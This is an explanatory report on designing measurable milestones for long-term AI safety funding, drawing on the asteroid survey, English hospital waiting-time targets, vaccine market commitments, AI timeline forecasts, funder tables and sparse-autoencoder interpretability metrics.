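# Measurable milestones for long-term AI safety funding

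## What a measurable safety target is and why slow decades might need one

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or people losing control of it. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations fund this work. A measurable safety target is a result stated in advance, with a test and usually a date, so that outsiders can judge whether a programme has achieved it. One example is knowing the location of 90 percent of the world's most powerful AI chips by 2035.

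Measurable safety targets respond to a difficulty in funding prevention. When a foundation's board sets its annual budget, it cannot tell a year in which safety work prevented a disaster from one in which the work was useless but the danger had not yet arrived. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, contrasts this with climate campaigning, where campaigners can measure warming and point to new wind farms and jobs. It describes progress in AI safety as either intangible, such as a slightly better understanding of neural networks, or negative: "another year has gone by without an apocalypse". The essay also warns that any specific goal will be arbitrary, because nobody knows the level of capability at which people would lose control of an AI system. It compares such a goal to the 2°C limit on warming, which is a rallying cry rather than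 a property of the climate.

### The asteroid survey

The clearest model comes from astronomy. In 1998 the United States Congress asked NASA to find, within ten years, 90 percent of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth) that measure a kilometre or more across. NASA (1998) set up an office for the work that July and estimated the population at 2,000. The goal, known as Spaceguard, had a population, an estimate of completeness and a date. An object of this size strikes about once in half a million years by the estimate of NASA (2017), so impacts could not be used to measure progress, but the number of known objects changed every month. Astronomers knew of 410 by the middle of 2000, according to SpaceRef (2000), and Harris and Morrison (2002), in *NEO News*, counted 587 by January 2002. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth*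 (2010) records that NASA was close to the goal by 2009. In December 2011, about three years after the deadline, ECN (2011) reported that the NASA astronomer Amy Mainzer had announced the survey was complete, with 93 percent found.

The history is messier in detail. The 410 objects found by 2000 were about a fifth of the population that NASA had announced two years before. Yet astronomers at the time put the survey roughly halfway to 90 percent, which implies a population of only about 900. The estimate had halved, which doubled the survey's apparent progress without any new discoveries. (The 2017 estimate was 934, so the revision has held up well.) Observers also did not measure size directly. Harris and Morrison note that the working rule was to count any asteroid above a certain brightness. Even the number found can fall. Finding 93 percent of "about 1,000" objects would mean some 930,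 but NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874, with about 50 still to find, presumably because astronomers have since re-estimated some sizes. People also disagreed about whether the ten years ended at the beginning or the end of 2008.

### Milestones, coverage and Goodhart's law

Suppose a town council promises to fill 90 percent of the potholes on its roads by April. The promise is a milestone, which is a stated result, with a test and usually a date, that people can judge met or not met. Coverage is the share of a defined whole that someone has dealt with, and the denominator is that whole. Here, the denominator is every pothole in the town, and coverage is the share filled. The council does not know how many potholes there are, so it counts the ones that residents report by telephone. Those reports are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the council cares about,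 which is safe roads.

If the road crew's bonus depends on the share of reports closed, the crew can earn it by filling the shallow holes first or by leaving the telephone unanswered, and the figure can improve without the roads getting any better. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Spaceguard worked as well as it did partly because asteroids do not react when astronomers count them. AI companies and research groups do react to being measured, and some may present general progress as progress in safety, a practice that critics call safety-washing.

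The stage of the work that a target measures also matters. Input targets measure resources, chiefly money and staff. Output targets measure what the work produces, such as tools and reports, and outcome targets measure the reduction in risk. Inputs are the easiest to count but the weakest evidence of progress. After the first asteroid goal, Congress set a second one, to find 90 percent of objects larger than 140 metres by 2020. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) reports the finding of NASA's inspector general that the agency had located just 10 percent of them, despite a tenfold rise in funding over five years. A funder who tracked only the budget would have concluded that the search was going well. Outcomes are the strongest evidence but the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not occur. Most workable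 targets therefore measure outputs, and the debate is over how closely a given output tracks risk.

### Five tests for a target

Five questions help to separate a target that could carry a long budget from one that only looks precise.

1. Does the target have a defined denominator? "Understand how AI models work" has none. The size of the whole may be uncertain, as it was for asteroids, provided that somebody publishes an estimate and revises it in the open.
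2. Can an outsider check the result? Observers send their sightings of near-Earth objects to a common clearing house, the Minor Planet Center, which had received 496.6 million observations by August 2025. NASA does not mark its own work in private.
3. Can a funder estimate the cost of the next step? A board that has paid for coverage of 40 percent needs some idea of what 50 percent will cost, and whether the remaining cases are harder than the ones already done.
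4. Does the target survive a change in how developers build AI? A target written for one kind of system may mean nothing for its successor.
5. Does meeting it reduce harm? A programme can reach its number and leave the danger where it was.

Spaceguard does well on the first two tests. On the third, it did well for large objects but badly for small ones. NASA commissioned a feasibility study of searching for smaller objects in August 2002 because, according to NASA's *A Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search*, the first search was going well. But by August 2025, five years after the deadline, observers had found 11,373 objects over 140 metres, or 45 percent, and had about 14,000 left to find. On the fifth test, the answer is indirect, because a catalogue shows that most known asteroids are not on course to hit the Earth and gives warning of any that are, but does not deflect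 them.

The fourth test hardly arises in astronomy, because asteroids do not change as technology does, but it may be the hardest test in AI. Second Thoughts offers a ban on models above one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as an example of a possible goal. Such a limit assumes that danger grows with size. But according to the summary in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence finds that the strategy of using ever more data and computing power is running into constraints. Developers are shifting towards systems that reason at length and use more computation while they answer. A limit on parameters would miss much of this shift. A target meant to last twenty years will probably face several changes of this kind.

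### Why plan for slow decades when AI is advancing fast

A proposal to plan for decades needs justification in late 2026, because evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites figures from two leading developers. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. METR, which measures AI capabilities, recently estimated that Anthropic makes progress about twice as fast as it did historically, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

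Based on that estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and the group says it published in haste and may have made modelling errors. The forecast also shifted sharply from August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter than before, and its most bullish member gave an even chance of the same event before 2029.

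Others have also shortened their forecasts. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) was five to ten years away. He had cut that to two or three years by the time of an interview reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

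The slow forecasts come mostly from surveys. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Its demanding definition requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 and 25 percent implies about a four-in-five chance of no such agreement by 2039, though this is only rough because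 medians do not strictly multiply.

Forecasts in a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In December 2024, its 1,580 respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, notes that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap and that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 52 percent thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 22 percent thought that it already exists.

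The evidence from inside the companies is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so both findings could be right. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

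Slow forecasts should get less weight than their medians suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters among the worst. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours at 80 percent reliability. Before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours. In the AI Impacts survey series, the even-chance date has moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. All these surveys also predate METR's report on Anthropic.

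A funder can have good reason to prepare for slow decades without thinking them likely. Even thezvi, who thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is only somewhat less likely than not, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan which fails if the crucial events come later is not a good plan. Progress could also be slow without a technical obstacle, because companies or governments might agree to hold development back, a case the fastest forecasts exclude.

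### Whether money does more good in short or long timelines

A forecast alone does not tell a funder where to spend. It also matters how much good the money does in each possible world, a quantity that Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls leverage. This research note from January 2026 compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. For work meant to stop AI systems from seizing control, the calculation is

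leverage = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if no takeover occurs.

The second factor is the value of preventing a takeover, which is lower if the world would go badly anyway, for instance because a handful of people end up in charge of everything. Two of the contributors estimated this value by multiplying four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values hold influence, and that they then avoid serious errors of reflection or bargaining. One obtained 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other obtained 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (The first contributor's printed factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which does not change the ranking.) Both contributors' estimates are highest for 2035, at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times the 2027 value. Someone who could cut takeover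 risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore prefer to work on 2027 only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well clear that bar, but funders probably do not. If the critical period is a year away, there is a shortage of people, and it is hard to find projects that could make good use of tens of billions of dollars. With more time, a funder can build organisations and train staff, and may eventually be able to pay for AI systems that do research and remain under human control. But governments and other donors will also have had longer to act, so the best opportunities may be gone. Forethought concludes that funders who want to prevent takeover should concentrate on scenarios nearer to 2035. For work on making the future better if no takeover occurs, it tentatively favours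 longer timelines, such as 2045.

These estimates are a weak basis for a large budget. The contributors call many of their inputs guesses, and they say they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on a different day. The note also leaves out how likely each scenario is. If a given sum reduced risk equally in both worlds, 2035 would lose its advantage once 2027 was about one and a half times as likely as 2035, and the November forecasts may imply a ratio at least that high. A narrower argument still holds for large fortunes, because money that nobody can usefully spend before 2027 can only do good in a world that lasts longer.

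Much long-timeline research can wait, because urgent work has to happen now if AI comes soon, and there will be time for the rest if it comes late. This usual objection to funding long-timeline work early is less convincing for measurement, because a funder cannot see the trend since 2026 from a count that begins in 2036. Forethought makes the more general point that some work for long timelines loses value when people postpone it.

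The case for decades-long safety targets therefore depends on AI progress being slow. If automated researchers transform the field in 2027, a coverage goal for 2040 will have been a distraction, and the people who built the measuring system might have done more good elsewhere. Even if progress takes decades, it is uncertain whether a numerical target can keep a programme going for that long, and experience in other fields shows that targets can distort effort as well as sustain it.

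### Earlier attempts to list milestones

There is no accepted list of milestones for AI safety. Most published lists concern capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do and when. One attempt from the period of GPT-4 required each milestone to be clear and easy to evaluate, to relate to events that matter, to measure the question of interest directly instead of through a proxy, and to be impossible to satisfy by a fluke. "The first published fiction by a machine" fails the last requirement, because a stunt met it in 1984, when a publisher brought out a book by a computer program called Racter, decades before any program could sustain a plot.

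The same attempt proposed to measure the share of open requests for fixes to public software that an AI could resolve by itself. But once AI can resolve an easy class of request, those requests disappear from the denominator and only the difficult ones remain, so the score could stay flat while the technology improved. Its author saw the problem but had no firm solution.

Lists of safety milestones are much less developed. One public request for them, addressed to people who work on AI governance, gave two rough examples, a metric for how dangerous a model's capabilities are and a tool that can tell whether a model is trying to deceive its user. Neither example included a denominator, a test or a date, and the request received no replies.

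## What happens when money is tied to a number

Philanthropists provide most of the AI safety money that outsiders can count, and they usually pay organisations in advance for a fixed period of work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, including $352 million in August.

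Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 funders as of 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
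| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

The totals are rough sums of the rows. Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses and warns that some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is $58 million higher than Coefficient's own because it counts two entire grant funds rather than only the AI safety work. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not yet published a list of its safety grants. Coefficient's figures are commitments, some for work in 2028 or 2029. Even so, giving has probably about tripled in a year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey with data to 2024, cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019.

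The list leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams. Governments and companies fund some schemes jointly with philanthropists, such as the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million led by Britain's AI Security Institute. Four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year from the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Leading AI companies and several philanthropies set up another joint fund, of more than $10 million, in October 2023 (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). Manifund thinks that fund is now winding down. Spending inside the companies is much harder to estimate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put it at around $32 million a year across four developers, but that estimate assumed Anthropic had 164 employees and is badly out of date.

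### A few donors and short grants

More than half of the money expected in 2026 comes from Coefficient, whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Funders can also shut down suddenly, as the FTX Future Fund did. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. It shut down that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and many recipients had to return their grants.

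Future money may be even more concentrated. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future giving, includes only two sources of money in its core result: the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. Both depend on the value of AI companies, which would probably fall if AI progress slowed for decades. A long safety programme might then lose much of its funding in the conditions it was meant for.

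Grants are short compared with the programmes under discussion. In a 2025 call for better tests of dangerous AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Longer commitments are unusual. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, received $11 million over five years in 2021, and the German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years. A programme with a target for 2045 would need nine or ten two-year grants in a row, and at each renewal the funder could lose interest or run out of money.

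Coefficient is also trying to move faster. It approved an initial $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, and it has a team planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. It says most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer.

### Four ways to pay for a result

A grant pays for effort, so the funder loses the money if the work fails. *AI safety prizes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this push funding and contrasts it with pull funding, where the funder pays after someone succeeds. Funders can also combine the two.

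**Stage-gated programmes.** The funder divides a project into stages and releases money for the next stage only if the team passes a test at the end of the current one. The funder risks only one stage's money at a time, while the team risks losing its income at each gate. Each stage is usually larger than the last, and funding stops after the final one unless someone has budgeted for upkeep. ARIA, a British research agency, divides its Safeguarded AI programme into phases. Much philanthropy uses a looser version. When Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making service, announced its first round in 2026, its tentative list of funders had Moskovitz giving about $5 million at first, and $10 million over the first year if it went well, a condition with no test that an outsider could apply.

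**Prizes.** The sponsor names a result and pays whoever achieves it. Entrants bear nearly all the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that SafeBench, the center's competition for new safety tests, attracted nearly 100 submissions and divided $250,000 among eight winners. More than 90 percent of the entries therefore won nothing, which is hard on entrants with no other salary. The sponsor keeps the money if nobody wins, and neither side has any further obligation once someone does.

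*AI safety prizes* argues that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and anyone can verify a solution. It considers them promising for hardware that monitors computing power, because an engineer can write a detailed specification, but unpromising for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), because nobody can yet say precisely what a solution would look like. One commenter on the essay thought that people who like prizes overrate the value of a large prize and underrate the work of finding entrants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is now testing the idea on an institutional problem, with a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories.

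**Advance market commitments.** Donors promise to top up the price of a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet makes in sufficient quantity. Developers pay for the research and factories, and donors pay only for units that meet the specification and that someone orders. A well-written contract obliges the supplier to keep selling at a low price after the subsidy runs out. For AI, the same essay suggests a commitment to buy a set number of devices that would convert data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them.

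**Goals written into law.** A legislature sets a number and a date and makes an agency responsible for meeting them. Taxpayers bear the financial risk, and officials bear a political risk that depends on what the law prescribes for a miss. In 2015 the British parliament required the government to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. The government cut spending to 0.5 percent in 2021 without repealing the law, because the law required only a statement to Parliament after a miss. Meeting a legal goal doesn't automatically release or renew any money either. The legislature decides the annual budget separately, and it can let the goal lapse or set a harder one, as Congress did after its first asteroid target.

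### Waiting times in English hospitals

The best evidence on what strong targets do to a large organisation comes from the English health service. In 2001 the government began a policy that critics called "targets and terror". It set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment and lowered it in steps: 18 months by March 2001, 15 a year later, then 12, then nine, and six by the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results and graded hospitals from zero to three stars. Twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

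Scotland had a very similar health service but did not adopt the regime, so economists could use it as a comparison. Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues did this in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008). They measured the share of people on each country's waiting list who had waited more than six, nine and 12 months, and compared the change in England with the change in Scotland. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any trend that the two countries share. Long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the gap differed. The number of people in England who had waited over six months fell from more than a quarter of a million in the spring of 2000 to almost zero by the end of 2005.

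The shorter waits might have come from England's much higher health spending, or from hospitals neglecting things that nobody counted. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by the same team, examined both possibilities. It compared hospitals within England that were under more or less pressure from the targets, which helps to separate the effect of the targets from that of extra money. The hospitals under more pressure improved more, and the team found no sign that they had diverted effort from less closely monitored care.

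Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reached a more negative view in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), which collects findings from auditors, inspectors and parliamentary inquiries. Government auditors found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At one eye hospital, managers met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 people lost their sight over two years. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of their entering the building, so some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under an eight-minute limit.

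The two accounts are compatible, because Propper's team measured averages across the whole service, and an average can improve a great deal while some hospitals cheat and a few patients come to serious harm. Nobody knows how common the cheating was, because nobody audited the figures systematically. When the Audit Commission, a public watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts, it found deliberate misreporting at three. That would not explain a fall of a quarter of a million, but it is a high rate for an offence that people try to hide, and spot checks miss some cases.

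Waiting times were also unusually easy to improve with a target. Patients, doctors and ministers all agreed that waits were too long, and shorter waits are close to what patients actually want. The government could also dismiss the managers, a power that a foundation does not have over the head of an AI company. Even so, the gains did not last. A later standard required that 92 percent of patients wait no more than 18 weeks, but hospitals fell below it in 2016 and were still missing it in 2025. The target had worked for a few years while budgets grew rapidly, but it did little to preserve the gains once money was tight.

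### The vaccine commitment

Pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that causes pneumonia and meningitis, used to kill hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries that could not pay enough to interest vaccine manufacturers. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion toward buying vaccines for these countries. Economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who helped develop the idea, assess the result in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

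Each manufacturer that joined agreed to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. It received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of them, with the donors' fund paying the difference. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much capacity it promised, and a company that built no factory got nothing. The annual target was 200 million doses, so a company that promised 30 million a year could draw 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. That would cover the extra $3.50 on about 64 million of the 300 million doses it had to supply over the decade.

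By 2020 three vaccines had come through the scheme and more than 150 million children had received one. Kremer and his co-authors cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. That estimate covers the whole vaccination programme, so the commitment deserves credit only for the part that would not have happened without it. There was no control group. The closest comparison is the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. It became available at around the same time without a similar commitment, and it spread through poor countries more slowly. That supports the case for the commitment, though the two vaccines also had different supply problems.

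The first two pneumococcal vaccines were already in late development when the donors signed, so the pilot is good evidence that a commitment can get factories built and doses delivered, but weak evidence that it can bring about an invention. Kremer and his co-authors also distinguish near technologies from distant ones, because a contract for a distant technology has to specify a product that nobody has seen. The data-centre device is somewhere between the two, and a solution to alignment is much further away than any vaccine was.

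### The price of the last few points

Coverage goals have a cost problem of their own, which appears even if nobody cheats. Suppose a programme deals with the same fraction of whatever is left each year. After t years its coverage is

C = 1 − e^(−kt),

where k is the speed of the work. Rearranging gives t = −ln(1 − C)/k. Half coverage takes 0.69/k years and 90 percent takes 2.30/k, which is 3.3 times as long whatever the value of k. Reaching 99 percent takes 6.6 times as long.

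Now suppose that a funder spends $10 million a year and reaches 50 percent after ten years.

| Years | Coverage at the end | Points added | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50% | 50 | $2m |
| 11–20 | 75% | 25 | $4m |
| 21–30 | 87.5% | 12.5 | $8m |
| 31–40 | 93.75% | 6.25 | $16m |

The programme passes 90 percent coverage a little after its 33rd year, having spent about $332 million. The first 50 percent cost $100 million. With a yearly budget B, the next percentage point costs B/(100k(1 − C)), which is twice the starting cost at 50 percent coverage and ten times the starting cost at 90 percent.

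This explains why late cuts are tempting. The programme adds 6.7 points in its first year but only about 0.7 in its 34th, for the same $10 million. By then, the people who set it up have probably retired. A new programme offers about ten times as much visible progress, and a board that compares the two on points per dollar will move the funding to the new one.

The board would be right to stop early if every point of coverage prevented the same amount of harm, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Stopping early would have mattered even less in the asteroid survey, since the biggest objects are the brightest and astronomers tend to find them first. In AI, the last tenth may well be the dangerous part, because it is likely to include hidden chips, incidents that companies have kept quiet and behaviour that researchers cannot explain. A programme that stopped at 90 percent might therefore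 have spent its money on the cases that mattered least.

A funder who intends to finish can plan for slowing progress in two ways. The first is to let the budget grow. If doubling the money doubles the speed, a programme can add the same number of points every year and reach 90 percent in the same 33 years for the same $332 million, but its annual budget has to rise from about $3.9 million to $39 million, which few boards would approve in advance. The second is to set each milestone as halving what remains. Each halving costs $100 million in this example, so the programme would meet four equal milestones in 40 years and never appear to stall.

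The formula is a simplification, and better tools could raise k as the work goes on. If AI systems take over much of the labour, the last points might even cost less than the first. A funder cannot count on this, because the easiest cases will usually have been dealt with by then.

### When the thing being measured changes

Much of what AI safety funders might count changes in meaning over time, whereas a six-month wait meant the same thing in 2005 as in 2001, and a dose of vaccine protects a child in much the same way each year. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy noted that when FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out, leading models scored under 2 percent, and that OpenAI's o3 soon reached 25 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a score of 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, which was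 added later. FrontierMath measures capability, but safety tests also become outdated. Cybench, a test of AI hacking skills, won one of the three top SafeBench prizes, and government institutes had used it to examine new models before release. The 2025 call nevertheless described it as measuring only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability.

Funders have known for some time that milestones can become outdated. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda, asked for ways to build benchmarks that would not quickly become obsolete, and criticised developers for setting their capability thresholds by intuition. *AI safety prizes* warns that a prize for a particular approach to interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, could be much less relevant within a year. It cites declining interest in sparse autoencoders, which break a network's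 activity into recognisable features.

The coverage formula can account for coverage that goes out of date because new models replace the ones researchers have explained or new chips replace the ones inspectors have located. If a fraction d of existing coverage lapses each year, coverage changes at the rate k(1 − C) − dC and settles at k/(k + d) instead of approaching 100 percent. With about a tenth of its coverage lapsing each year, the same $10 million programme levels off at 41 percent and never reaches its first milestone. Holding coverage at 90 percent would require k to be nine times d. That would cost about $130 million a year for as long as the technology keeps changing, again assuming that speed rises in proportion to funding.

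The hospital and vaccine studies give no estimate of d, because it was close to zero in both. They are a reasonable guide to how people behave when their jobs or profits depend on a number, since AI companies and research groups are unlikely to be more scrupulous than hospital managers, but they are a poor guide to cost. A funder would need to measure the lapse rate for AI before promising any level of coverage, and would have to pay for upkeep as well as discovery. A prize is a poor way to fund upkeep, because the winner has no obligations after being paid. The vaccine contracts are a closer model because they bound manufacturers to ten years of supply, but a similar contract for AI would require someone to specify in 2027 what the product should do in 2037.

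## Laboratory tests of how much of a large model can be explained

The share of an AI model that researchers can explain is difficult to use as a coverage target because they must first decide what total to measure it against. It seems a natural target, since the model is finite, its developer has a complete copy, and anyone with access can read every number in it. But OpenAI researchers accounted for 98 percent of what one part of GPT-4 was doing by one measure from interpretability research, and had found less than 2 percent of what was there by another.

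### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers alters in turn. Each layer calculates intermediate numbers along the way, and each of these is called a neuron. A few neurons have a clear meaning, but most become active in response to many unrelated things, because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. This makes it hard to explain the model one neuron at a time.

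Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), gives the example of a feature for genres of music that express discontent. The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a large model's activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one on GPT-4. It works in two steps:

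z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and E, D and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns. The first step scores every feature in a large dictionary, which had 16 million entries for GPT-4. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, where k is a small number such as 32. The second step multiplies each remaining feature by its score and adds the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, many features come to represent something recognisable. A person or another AI model then reads passages where a feature is active and labels it.

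A list of features shows what a model represents but not how it uses the information. To learn how it does, researchers trace circuits, which are sets of parts that work together to produce a behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, used to complete the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this account by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

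### The fraction of loss recovered

If a set of features captured everything that matters in x, the model would work just as well with the reconstruction in its place. Researchers can check this by splicing x̂ into the running model and measuring the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual score is

fraction of loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the part removed − original loss).

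Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 9.0, while replacing them with their reconstruction raises it only to 3.3. The score is (9.0 − 3.3)/(9.0 − 3.0) = 5.7/6.0, or 95 percent.

This makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because a loss of 9.0 is a poor baseline. The layers pass information through a shared channel, and setting it to zero erases almost everything the model has computed so far. At a loss of 9.0, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in 8,000, and almost any reconstruction will do better. The table shows the same reconstruction's score against two other baselines, using invented losses.

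| What replaces the part | Loss | Score of the same reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 9.0 | 95% |
| Its average activity | 5.0 | 85% |
| A cheap, crude reconstruction | 3.6 | 50% |

Gao and colleagues recognised the problem. Their GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2 percent against a baseline that replaced the activations with zeros, but they preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a language model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the autoencoder's reconstruction spliced in. It would take about 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Loss falls slowly as developers add computing power, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in computing power. The test replaced activations at only one point, five-sixths of the way through the network, and used passages only 64 tokens long.

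The lower figure is more informative, but it doesn't measure how much of GPT-4 anyone understands. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary big enough to give every possible list of activations its own entry would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many of the 16 million features were active in no clear pattern and that the researchers had no good way to check their interpretations.

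### Other denominators

Counting features seems simpler, but calculating coverage this way requires an estimate of the total, which is very uncertain. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At one billion, coverage would be about 3 percent. OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. Its 16 million would be 1.6 percent of one billion but 0.0016 percent of one trillion. Those two totals differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas astronomers revised their estimate of the number of large asteroids by a factor of two.

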